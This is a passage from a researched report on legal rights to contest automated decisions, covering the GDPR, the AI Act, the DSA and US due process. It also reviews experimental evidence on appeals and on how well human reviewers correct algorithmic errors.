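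Article 22 is much weaker on what happens when the objector is right. It lets a person contest a decision but sets no grounds on which the challenge should succeed, so in Kaminski and Urban's scheme it is a standard that covers only procedure. Article 16 is firmer. It requires an organisation to correct inaccurate personal data without undue delay, though this duty is harder to apply when the inaccurate statement comes from a chatbot. Kerr could use Article 16 to have the 2,900 corrected to 1,100. Neither article expressly obliges the agency to run her application again and pay the arrears, although refusing would be hard to defend before a regulator or a court.

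She can take the case to both a national data protection authority and a court. The authority has to handle her complaint and tell her the outcome, and it can order an organisation to change its processing or ban the processing. The GDPR can therefore force a change to the model or the policy of using it, but only if a regulator or court decides to order one.

### The right to an explanation after Dun and Bradstreet Austria

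Someone who wants to contest a decision first has to find out how the organisation reached it. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, but for years it was unclear how much information that meant. The Court of Justice answered that question on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun and Bradstreet Austria*.

A mobile phone company refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a 10-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun and Bradstreet. CK asked how the assessment worked. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun and Bradstreet to explain, but the firm invoked its trade secrets. A Vienna court eventually asked the Court of Justice what explanation the firm owed CK.

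The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to CK's data, in a form that CK could understand. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough. The Court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have led to a different result might be enough.

That suggestion amounts to a counterfactual explanation, which would not help Reid prove that he was wrongly refused. The ruling helps Kerr more. Article 15 also entitles her to a copy of the data, and once she sees 2,900 listed for March, she will know what to contest.

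The Court also limited the use of trade secrets as a reason to withhold information. A company that wants to withhold something must show it to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's. National law may not automatically bar access whenever a trade secret is at stake. Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation. A person who wins such a case gets an explanation but still has to use it in a second dispute to challenge the decision itself.

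### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the AP fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for breaching Article 22 and for telling drivers too little about automated decisions. The European Data Protection Board's summary of the decision, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, covers incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts temporarily when it flagged suspected fraud or when customers' ratings were too low, and permanently when the ratings stayed low. Blocked drivers earned nothing through Uber.

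The case did not test how much human involvement is enough, because the Dutch data protection authority (AP) found none. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French authority that worked with the AP, describes a "complete absence of human intervention". A 2023 Amsterdam Court of Appeal judgment, in a separate case that drivers brought against Uber, is more useful on this point. Uber argued that its staff had taken part in the decisions, but the court found their part little more than symbolic.

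The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, complained to CNIL on behalf of 171 of the drivers, so they did not have to object individually. CNIL passed the case to the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters. Several submitters in *Conceptualising Contestability* wanted this kind of representation. But a driver whose account Uber had blocked in 2020, the year the association complained, waited six years for a regulator to say that the block was unlawful.

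The drivers also receive nothing from the fine and would have to claim compensation separately. The AP did establish that Uber had stopped the violations. According to Hennis, Uber now says that people take part in these decisions and that drivers can challenge them. If the complaint led to that change, it was a system correction, because it altered Uber's policy of using the software for every driver. The fine can't have caused the change, since it came four years after the last incident, but the investigation may have.

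Uber has appealed, and on 8 October 2026 the European Data Protection Board reported that there was no final judicial decision. The fine, which is less than half the legal maximum of 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, may well change. PPC Land cites an analysis which found that companies had overturned or were still challenging close to 40 per cent of the 7.1 billion euros in fines announced under the GDPR.

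### Proposed changes to Article 22, and the British reform

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that would rewrite the first half of Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may make automated decisions. A company could rely on the contract exception even if an employee could have made the decision. People would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision, so the main effect would be to permit more automated decisions and leave people to object afterwards.

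The governments of the member states, which negotiate through the Council, seem to have resisted. In March, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that the Council's first compromise text had apparently dropped the change to Article 22. That was an early draft, and the Council settled its negotiating position only on 21 October, the date of its press release *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament still had no position the next day, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments on privacy, by the count in *Ranking*, from the Austrian privacy organisation noyb. The existing Article 22 remains in force until the institutions agree on a text.

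Britain has already made such a change through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. These came into force on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions by software alone if they tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter limits apply where the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. Article 22A also puts the test of "meaningful human involvement" into the statute.

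Under the British version, the agency may lawfully send Kerr an automatic refusal the same evening, and a person has to look at it only if she asks. The Act doesn't require that person to reverse a wrong refusal. British benefit claimants have a stronger right under social security law, because an appeal tribunal can replace the department's decision with its own, within the limits described earlier.

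### The AI Act

The GDPR focuses on individuals and their data. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, treats AI systems more like products on the market and gives the people they affect only two rights.

The first is the right to an explanation in Article 86. It applies to decisions based on the output of a "high-risk" system, such as one used for hiring, credit scoring or public benefits. If the decision significantly affects a person in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, the organisation must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 covers decisions in which an official took a real part. But it contains no right to a review and no duty to reverse a decision, so Kerr would have to use her explanation in a challenge under some other law.

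The other is the right to complain under Article 85. Anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act may complain to the market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks products, even if they aren't personally affected. This is the widest standing in any of the laws considered here. The authority must take the complaint into account in its surveillance, but it doesn't have to investigate it or give the complainant a decision. A complaint under Article 85 is therefore feedback in the sense used here. However, the authority can make a company repair an AI system or take it off the market, which no caseworker or benefits tribunal can do.

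Parliament approved amendments to the Act in June 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council gave final approval later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amendments postpone the rules on high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and benefits. Articles 85 and 86 are in a part of the Act that has applied since August 2026. But Article 86 depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which is in the postponed part, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 until that part applies.

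### Complaints about online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act goes into far more detail, perhaps because platforms make so many decisions that disputes about them are routine. Suppose a baker posts a photo of a bread knife and a platform's software removes it as an advertisement for weapons. Under Article 17, the platform must give the baker a statement of reasons, explaining which rule it applied, the facts it relied on, any use of automated means, and how to object.

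Article 20 gives Lopes at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform decided to leave it up. The platform may not decide complaints by automated means alone, and suitably qualified staff must supervise the decisions. If Lopes's complaint contains sufficient grounds to think that the photo breaks neither the law nor the platform's terms, the platform must reverse the removal without undue delay.

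No other law in this section sets out a duty to correct so plainly. The weakness is that the platform decides whether the grounds are sufficient. Under Article 21, Lopes can take that question to a dispute settlement body of her choice that a national regulator has certified as independent and expert. The body normally has 90 days to decide. If she wins, the platform pays the body's fees and refunds her reasonable expenses. If she loses, she doesn't have to pay the platform's costs unless she acted in bad faith.

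The platform must engage with the process in good faith, but the body's decision isn't binding, so the platform can choose whether to restore the photo. Lopes can still go to court, though few people would sue over a photo.

Neither article lets her challenge the classifier that mistook the knife for a weapon. If she wins, the platform restores her photo, but the software keeps removing other bakers' photos of knives. Other parts of the Act deal with the system as a whole. Platforms must publish figures on complaints and reversals, and the largest ones must assess and reduce the risks their services create. Thousands of reversals under one policy could prompt a regulator to question the platform, but Lopes can't require anyone to do so.

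### Due process and federal rules in the United States

American law has no general equivalent of Article 22. Statutes for particular sectors regulate private companies. The credit-reporting law, for example, requires companies to investigate disputes. For public programmes, the most important protection is the Constitution's rule that government may not deprive a person of property without due process of law.

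In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that due process protects welfare payments and that the government must offer a hearing before ending them. The recipient must receive notice of the reasons and a chance to answer the evidence before an impartial decision-maker. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits, the Court allowed the hearing to take place after payments had stopped. It set out three factors for deciding how much procedure a person is due: how much the person stands to lose, how likely the current procedure is to produce a mistake and how much an extra safeguard would help, and the burden that safeguard would place on the government.

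Kerr would do well on this test. She could lose her home, payroll clerks do make mistakes, and a phone call to the school costs almost nothing. But she would first have to show that she has a protected interest, which is harder because she is applying for a benefit she has never received. The Supreme Court has not settled whether an applicant can have such an interest, although many lower courts have accepted that one can. If the agency had been paying her and stopped, her interest would be much clearer.

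An official who hears a person's case can reverse the agency's refusal, and the agency has to obey. A court that finds a breach of due process will more often order a proper notice and a new hearing, which the person might still lose, because the Constitution guarantees a fair procedure but not a correct result.

Under the reasoning in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), Kerr could demand a hearing about her pay but not about the 0.7 cut-off. In that case, the Supreme Court refused an individual hearing to a property owner after Colorado raised every valuation in Denver by 40 per cent. It reasoned that when a rule affects nearly everyone, people must seek to change it through politics. But Kerr has another route under *Mathews*, which has courts consider the risk of error across cases generally. If a group of claimants showed that the agency's procedure was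 wrong about one applicant in ten, they could ask a court to forbid it for everybody.

Federal agencies must also follow M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum on AI from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. When appropriate, agencies must give those affected timely human review and a chance to appeal, and may use their existing appeal procedures to do so. The 2024 memorandum it replaced had also required agencies to notify people whom AI had affected negatively. The newer list of minimum practices omits this requirement, and people who don't know that AI played a part in a refusal are less likely to appeal.

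M-25-21 also governs whether an agency may keep using a system. Agencies had a year to put the minimum practices in place, and they must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply unless a senior official grants a waiver. But the memorandum is a White House instruction to federal agencies, so someone denied an appeal would usually have to sue under another law. It also doesn't cover the state agencies that run many American benefit programmes.

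### Colorado's unfinished rules

Colorado has tried to give people similar rights against private companies. A 2024 statute would have let people who received an adverse decision correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. The legislature postponed it to June 2026, and the state has since turned to a newer statute, the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Act. The rules for the newer statute are not yet final; the Colorado Department of Law published an interim draft on 6 October 2026.

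Kerry Thornhill, a master's student at the University of North Texas, filed a comment on the draft and summarised it in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. In one example, an employer rejects a job applicant and discloses that it considered "employment information", which gives her nothing specific to challenge. If the employer discloses that its records show four months of relevant experience and that it requires twelve, she can argue that the record is wrong, that the employer misapplied the requirement, or that it drew the wrong conclusion from her history.

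Thornhill also asks for reviewers with authority to change the decision, records made during the review of what the reviewer considered, and protection against avoidable harm while the review is pending. Those records would give an inspector evidence that an override rate can't provide. But these are one person's proposals, and the department had not adopted them. The comment also separates correcting a wrong fact from questioning a company's reliance on a score. Kerr needs only a fact corrected, while Reid needs to question the reliance on a score.

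### A power to stop the system

All these laws let people dispute a decision, but hardly any lets the person affected stop the system that made it. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) argues that lawmakers have neglected the question of stopping AI systems in general. They treat "kill switches" as an engineering problem, but the law must also settle who may stop a system, what evidence justifies stopping it and whose knowledge counts. Perez examined 40 legal and policy instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none fully covered how to coordinate a stop or when the system may resume.

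Perez also had two language models from different companies classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI, and kept 1,213 for analysis. In roughly 80 per cent, nobody stopped the system. Where someone could have stopped it but didn't, the obstacle was mostly a lack of technical means for physical harms and AI agents, and mostly a lack of legal or institutional authority for informational, economic and societal harms.

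That might happen at Kerr's agency. Its engineers could switch off automatic refusals in an afternoon. A caseworker who had seen the same payroll error 50 times would know that the refusals should be switched off, but couldn't order the engineers to do it. The AI Act requires that a person overseeing a high-risk system can interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", but the organisation that uses the system chooses the overseer. Kerr can't use the button and has no right to have anyone consider using it.

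Older and more general laws already contain powers to stop a system, even if laws about AI seldom do. A European data protection authority can ban a use of personal data, and an American court can forbid an agency to use an unconstitutional procedure. Perez describes one such improvised stop. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's AI models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone until it could restore access in stages. The government did not need a special AI law to bring about the stop, but the stop was much wider than the order required.

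Some harmful incidents are single mistakes, and the right response is to correct the mistake and leave the system running. The 80 per cent figure therefore does not measure how often somebody should have stopped the system.

Stopping a system can also do harm. If Kerr's agency shut down its model, it would delay approvals as well as refusals, and thousands of people with no complaint might wait months for their rent money. Perez illustrates this danger with escalators. Anyone may stop one by pressing a red button, but an unnecessary stop can injure riders. Giving everyone this power also doesn't ensure that people will use it when they should. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston walked past a man trapped in an escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he later died.

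A more modest power would suspend the decision for the person who objects and leave the system running for everyone else. American law did this in *Goldberg*, which required welfare payments to continue until the hearing. Article 18 of the GDPR is a weaker version, which lets a person who disputes the accuracy of her data stop the organisation from using it while it checks. Thornhill's proposed protection during a review is another. This removes most of the pressure on people in Kerr's position, because an agency that must keep paying until it reviews a case has a reason to review it quickly. It is less helpful to a new applicant, who has no payment to continue, and it costs the agency money when the objector is wrong.

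Suspending one decision does nothing for people who never object. To protect them, a regulator acting on evidence from many cases is better placed to stop the system. One trigger could be the minimum error count that Agarwal and colleagues derive from reversals. If an agency had already conceded more mistakes than its error budget allows, it would have to suspend automatic refusals until it found the cause. Kerr would not need the power to stop the system herself, but her successful appeal would count towards the total. This rule would give the agency a reason to grant fewer appeals, so the reviewers would need to be independent of it.

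### The laws compared

| Law | Who may object | Who reviews | Must success change the outcome? | Can it reach the rule or model? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The person affected, or an association acting for her | The organisation's staff; then a regulator or court | Wrong data must change; no express duty to reverse the decision | Only through a regulator or court | In force; changes under negotiation |
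| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | The person affected | The organisation's staff; then the regulator or a court | No express duty to reverse | Only through the regulator or a court | In force since February 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A person affected by a high-risk system | Nobody; she receives an explanation | No | No | Doubtful before December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 85 | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach | Market surveillance authority | No; it need only take the complaint into account | Yes, if the authority chooses to act | Applies since August 2026 |
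| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Users, and people who reported a post | The platform, under qualified staff | Yes, if the grounds are sufficient | No | In force |
| Digital Services Act, Article 21 | The same people | A certified independent body | No; its decision does not bind | No | In force |
| US constitutional due process | People whom government deprives of a protected interest | An impartial official; then a court | Yes, if the hearing goes in her favour | Sometimes, by court order | In force |
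| US memorandum M-25-21 | People affected by high-impact federal AI | A human reviewer | No express duty to reverse | Agencies must stop systems that break the minimum practices | Issued April 2025 |
| Colorado's automated decisions act | People who receive an adverse decision | A human reviewer, on terms still in draft | Rules not final | Rules not final | Interim draft of rules, October 2026 |

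## Experiments on people who appeal

Most of these laws give people a firmer right to object than to have the result changed. The right to object could still be worth something if people value being heard for its own sake. Psychologists have studied whether they do since the 1970s, and researchers have more recently run similar experiments on decisions made by software.

### Speaking before and after the decision

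The social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker simulated legal disputes and varied how much control the disputants had. *Procedural Justice*, a handbook chapter by Bobocel and Gosse, describes the central finding that disputants who could present their own evidence thought the procedure was fairer, even when a third party alone decided the verdict. The psychologist Robert Folger later named this kind of control "voice". Researchers have replicated the finding many times, including with people who disliked their result.

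Thibaut and Walker believed that people want voice because it may win them a better result. If that were the only reason, Kerr would value a phone call with an official only if the official could restore her benefit.

In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), E. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested whether having a say makes a procedure seem fairer. Students worked on a task towards a goal that an experimenter set. Some could give their views before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, when it was too late to change it, and the rest had no say. Students who spoke beforehand judged the procedure fairest, but even those who spoke too late judged it fairer than those who had no say. A feeling of control explained only part of why having a say made the procedure seem fairer.

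So people seem to value both the chance of influence and the hearing itself. They may value the hearing because it shows that the organisation respects them. But students have little at stake in a laboratory work goal, and we can't tell from the experiment how long a sympathetic hearing would console someone who can't pay her rent.

Other studies disagree about how much expressing a view matters when it has no influence on the outcome. In *Self Appraisal 'Voice' and Perceptions of Justice* (2003), participants appraised their own written assignments, and researchers randomly promised them one of three levels of influence over the final evaluation. Participants who appreciated having a voice also tended to see the evaluation as more just. This is only a correlation, and people who already thought the evaluation was fair may have been more appreciative. *Testing a Model of Voice, Control, Procedural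 Justice, and Organizational Commitment* surveyed 157 production workers about budgeting at work. Voice was associated with perceived fairness through the control that workers thought it gave them, and the survey did not confirm a separate effect of expressing a view.

In Folger's 1977 experiment on unequal rewards, voice reduced people's sense of injustice even when it brought no improvement. But Folger and colleagues also described a "frustration effect", in which voice made people less satisfied if they still got a poor result and learned that their peers thought it unfair too. The claimant in CPAG's template letter, who won a correction and then saw the same false earnings return, could easily be in that position. If other claimants tell her the same thing happened to them, another invitation to share her views may only annoy her.

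The result also affects how much people care about the procedure. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, argue that researchers can't study the two separately, because the effect of each depends on the other. Fair procedure matters most to people who get an unfavourable result, so a considerate process may have its strongest effect on those with the most reason to appeal.

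### Whether offering an appeal makes software seem fairer

The evidence on automated decisions is divided. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (2020), Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios ran a large online experiment on social media moderation. They compared several appeal designs with no appeal, and asked people how fair, accountable and trustworthy they found the automated decision and how much control they felt. None of the designs improved these ratings.

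In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) got a more favourable result with 267 participants recruited online. Everyone read about Kim, a fictional bank customer whose loan application an algorithm had rejected. The researchers randomly varied whether the bank explained the decision, whether an employee checked cases in which the algorithm had low confidence, what kind of appeal Kim had, and whether the loan was for a home or a holiday. Participants then rated the fairness of the process by answering seven questions on a scale from −3 to 3.

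The right to appeal clearly raised these ratings. It accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation that the other factors left unexplained (a partial eta squared of 0.14). Explanations raised a separate rating, of how fairly the bank had informed Kim, with an effect size of 0.22. The employee's checks made no detectable difference to ratings of the process's fairness.

However, one of the seven questions was about whether the process allowed for correction, which is close to asking whether Kim could appeal. By far the largest effect of the appeal was on that question (0.46), so part of the overall improvement shows only that participants had noticed the appeal. Their ratings of Kim's voice and influence rose but stayed negative:

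| Average rating, from −3 to 3 | No appeal | Kim adds information and the same system decides again | A new human reviewer decides on the original information |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kim had a voice in the process | −1.84 | −0.81 | −0.65 |
| Kim had influence over the outcome | −1.69 | −1.21 | −1.30 |

Participants rated the two kinds of appeal about equally fair, but Kerr needs the one that accepts new information, so that she can submit her payslip. Reid's record is accurate, so he would probably do better with the human reviewer. In this experiment, fairness ratings were a poor guide to whether an appeal could correct a particular mistake.

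One possible reason the two studies differ is that people often want to dispute something that an appeal against a single decision can't change. The users in the Facebook study objected to the goals of moderation and to any use of automation. In a preliminary study for the loan experiment, Yurrita and colleagues asked 58 people what they would contest. Twenty-eight named the factors behind the decision or the weight the bank gave them, and ten named the use of AI. Addressing any of these objections would require a system correction, while an ordinary appeal offers at most a case correction.

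### What people want from a review

In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Henrietta Lyons and colleagues asked each participant to judge several review processes. Participants considered the process that let the person supply new information the fairest, because it gave people a voice. When they had to make trade-offs, they cared more about the type of review and how long it took than about whether a human or an algorithm did the reviewing. Yurrita and colleagues found no such preference, and suggest this is because each of their participants saw only one process and had nothing to compare it with.

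People tend to prefer a human reviewer when other things are equal. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, propose that this is because a human seems easier to influence. In their online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives also had a stronger preference for human review. That supports Thibaut and Walker's view that people want a say to get a better result. But being easy to influence is little evidence of accuracy, since a reviewer who is persuaded by Kerr's true payslip may also be persuaded by someone else's sad story.

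The largest of these studies, *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026), measured how much people value each feature of a hiring system. The researchers showed each of 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of imaginary systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather have judge them. The researchers set every system's features at random, so they could estimate the effect of an appeal, for example, by comparing how often people chose systems with and without one.

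| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the probability that people chose it, in percentage points |
|---|---:|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 |
| AI screens first and a human decides among those who pass, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Human review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
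| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

People valued a human decision-maker about as much as a two-thirds cut in wrongful rejections. They valued having AI screen applications before a human decides almost as highly as having AI only make suggestions to the human. But when AI screens first, the human never sees the applications it rejects, and so can't approve a good candidate the AI turned down. The audit ranked last, although it is the only procedural feature in the table that checks for patterns across many applicants.

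The contrast with Kim's bank, where human checks made no difference, may be due to the human's role. Wang and colleagues point out that the human in their study makes the decision, whereas the bank's employee only supervises. Wang's participants also had to choose between two systems.

Interviews and workshops have identified needs that a list of features misses and that an appeal form with a text box does little to meet. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes, asking them to imagine that a system proposed by the city of Amsterdam had flagged them for illegal holiday letting. The interviewees wanted to talk to officials to make sense of the decision, get help with their objection, including from others in the same position, and know who was responsible. In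 *Contestability For Content Moderation*, Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues (2021) ran design workshops on social media and similarly found that users wanted better communication, representation and some compassion.

### Whether an appeal is worth more when mistakes are common

Wang and colleagues designed their experiment mainly to test whether people value an appeal because it corrects mistakes. If they do, they should value it more when the system makes more mistakes. If a system wrongly rejects a share e of qualified applicants and an appeal reverses a share s of those rejections, the appeal helps s × e of the qualified applicants. For the same s, it helps three times as many when e is 30 per cent as when e is 10 per cent.

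The table allows a rough estimate of the expected difference. Cutting wrongful rejections by 20 percentage points raised a system's chance of being chosen by 28.5 points, or about 1.4 points for each point cut. At that rate, the 15.6 points added by an appeal are equivalent to about 11 fewer wrongful rejections per 100 qualified applicants. With an average error rate of 20 per cent, an appeal would have to reverse about 55 per cent of wrongful rejections to have that effect. An appeal that reversed the same share should add about 8 points when the error rate is 10 per cent and about 23 points when it is 30 per cent.

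The value of the appeal hardly changed. Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to treat any change of less than 5 points as negligible, and the result for appeals also passed a stricter test of 3 points. The calculation above is only a guide, because effects in this kind of experiment can't be converted exactly into one another, but a gap of 15 points is hard to reconcile with a change of less than 3.

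This counts against the idea that people value appeals only for the mistakes they correct, but it doesn't prove that they value dignity or respect. Participants knew that an appeal was available but not how often appeals succeeded. They may have doubted that an appeal would work at a company that made so many mistakes, or taken the offer of one as a sign that the company was better than its error rate suggested. Or they may have counted each system's attractive features without calculating their combined effect.

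People can respond to how useful an appeal is when it affects what they get. *School Choice with Appeals* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment at the University of Essex in which 1,022 participants ranked schools under two methods of assigning places. Under "immediate acceptance", a school gives its places straight away to the applicants who ranked it first. Someone who aims too high may lose a safer school as well, so hiding one's real favourite can help. Under "deferred acceptance", places stay provisional until the process ends, and in theory nobody gains by hiding a preference.

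Under immediate acceptance, the chance to appeal raised the share of truthful rankings from 28 to 39 per cent. Under deferred acceptance, the share rose only from 29 per cent to 32 or 33, depending on the appeal rule. The chance to appeal made more difference under immediate acceptance, where an honest ranking was risky, probably because it gave people some protection if their first choice failed. It changed the information people gave the system before anyone had received a decision, an effect that a survey of disappointed applicants would miss.

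### Imagined refusals and real corrections

None of the participants in the loan or hiring experiments had lost money or a job. Yurrita and colleagues chose to tell the story about Kim to limit the effect of a bad result, since people who get one tend to call the process unfair. This choice also removed the anger and worry that real objectors feel. In the hiring experiment, appeals were free and caused no delay, while real objectors have to find documents, wait, and sometimes read a second refusal. Someone who prefers a system with an appeal may never use it, so we can't infer the appeal rate (the share of adverse decisions that people appeal) from these preferences.

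People may also use a system without approving of it. In the hiring study, 7.8 per cent of participants doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but still intended to apply to employers that used it. Kerr has even less choice, since no other agency will pay her rent.

Satisfaction with an appeal also doesn't show that the appeal corrected anything. In the 1990 experiment, comments that came too late to change anything still made the process seem fairer. An agency could get a similar improvement by having a friendly official phone everyone who objects, even if that official had no power to change a payment. A satisfaction survey could easily favour that agency over one that corrected every wrong pay figure overnight but announced the corrections in a curt letter.

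A pleasant hearing might even reduce the number of corrections. If Kerr feels fairly treated after the phone call, she may not go on to a tribunal that could restore her benefit. The experiments described here did not test this, but the possibility is a reason to be careful when satisfaction scores rise while appeals fall. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, which also draws on the psychology of fair procedure, warns that appeals can become a performance and proposes a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any resulting changes to the rules. Outsiders could then see which of the two agencies had corrected its mistakes.

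## Tests of human and AI reviewers

Kerr needs a reviewer who notices that 2,900 is wrong and reverses the refusal, though people may also value a hearing that changes nothing. Most experiments on reviewers test a slightly different task, in which a person receives an algorithm's recommendation and can overrule it before the decision takes effect. The person has no complaint or new document to prompt a closer look.

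### When people overrule an algorithm

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee software. Green concluded that people mostly can't do the job these policies give them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty tools. Before agencies use an algorithm, Green wanted them to produce evidence that their form of oversight works.

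Later research doesn't suggest that people simply approve whatever the software proposes. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithmic advice, cites a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing the advice, though some may already have agreed with it. American judges who received the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for bail decisions, followed its recommendations 70 per cent of the time.

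Frequent overrides aren't necessarily a good sign. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 yes-or-no decisions wrong and an official reverses 30 of the 100. At best the official catches all 10 mistakes, but the other 20 reversals are then new mistakes, so the number of wrong decisions has doubled. An official who reverses more than twice as many decisions as the model gets wrong must make things worse overall. (Bail judges may have reasons to depart from a risk score that have nothing to do with its accuracy, so this doesn't condemn their 30 per cent.)

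In a 2019 experiment that *Man and machine* also covers, Green and Yiling Chen found that people who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted more accurately than people who didn't, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. In a 2025 study of 62 judges, some did outperform the algorithm, possibly because they are better at picking out what matters from information the algorithm doesn't have. Other judges' reasons for departing from the algorithm's advice are harder to defend, because in sentencing, age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges would do so.

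People also tend to blend their own view with the algorithm's when they should choose between them. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who work with an algorithm, cites research in which this habit made people rely too much on the algorithm when they knew better, and too little when they didn't. Kerr's score is 0.2 with the wrong pay and 0.9 with the right pay. A reviewer who believes her payslip should discard the old score. If the reviewer averages the two scores instead, the result is 0.55, which is below the 0.7 cut-off, and Kerr could lose her appeal.

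### Time and accountability

*Discretion in the Loop* cites other research which found that reviewers rely more on an algorithm when they have to decide quickly, at least where the algorithm performs better than people on average. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, cites a study of time pressure in real work. American patent examiners get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted, and the study found that they then search less and grant more patents, and that the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. Granting a patent may be the easier course for a hurried examiner, but a hurried benefits reviewer would probably find it easier to uphold the refusal.

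*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes five conditions for real oversight. Overseers should know that they may override the system, train on cases where it is known to be wrong, and see its confidence and limits when they decide. Overriding it shouldn't hurt their careers, and somebody should review their agreements with it as well as their disagreements. Training on known errors seems especially useful, because dermatologists in a 2020 study cited by the same source became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer.

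The condition about agreements matters because accountability can make reviewers too ready to agree with the AI or too ready to overrule it. If managers check only the overrides, staff will learn that agreeing is safer. But people who care how others see them may overrule good advice. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants received AI recommendations that they knew were 85 per cent accurate. The researchers gave one group reason to worry about how others saw them, although no money depended on it. That group followed the AI 4.5 percentage points less often and scored 2.7 points lower. From these figures, the researchers estimate that the answers the group substituted for the AI's were right only about 25 per cent of the time.

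Reviewers' behaviour can also change after a trial ends. A 2018 study cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier practice. An agency that tests its reviewers only in the first month may therefore learn little about how they will behave in the second year.

### The experiment at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

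The best evidence on whether a second review corrects decisions comes from a programme that did not use AI. The Board of Veterans' Appeals decides appeals from American veterans, mostly about disability compensation. A veteran who loses there can go to the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, which is independent of the Board. The court often remands cases, which means it sends them back to the Board for more work or a new decision. In 1998 the Board set up a quality review programme to find errors in its decisions before issuing them.

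The Board picked between 5 and 10 per cent of its judges' draft decisions at random. A team of full-time attorneys read these drafts and sent the judge a memorandum about any legal error they found, so that the judge could correct it. Because the selection was random, the reviewed and unreviewed decisions should have been otherwise alike. If the review prevented errors, the court should have remanded a smaller share of the reviewed decisions than of the unreviewed ones.

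*Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared reviewed and unreviewed cases in records of nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016, and found that the review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court remanded. The estimates were precise, so a large benefit is unlikely to have been missed. David Ames, one of the researchers, had run the review office. In Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (2019), he describes a growing suspicion that the office was not helping veterans.

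The attorneys were skilled, but they applied a much more forgiving standard than the court. Two of the researchers report in SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* that the attorneys flagged defective reasoning at one-sixth the court's rate in the same decisions. When the attorneys found no error in a decision and the veteran appealed, the court sent it back about three-quarters of the time.

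Ho and colleagues think the programme was probably ineffective by design. The Board used the same reviews to calculate the "accuracy rate" it reported to Congress, which was between 91 and 95 per cent, so every error the attorneys found lowered that figure. The Board was also under pressure to decide more cases. One judge told the researchers, "I could have integrity here or I could stay employed." The Board's output rose from 52,661 decisions in 2017 to 85,288 in 2018.

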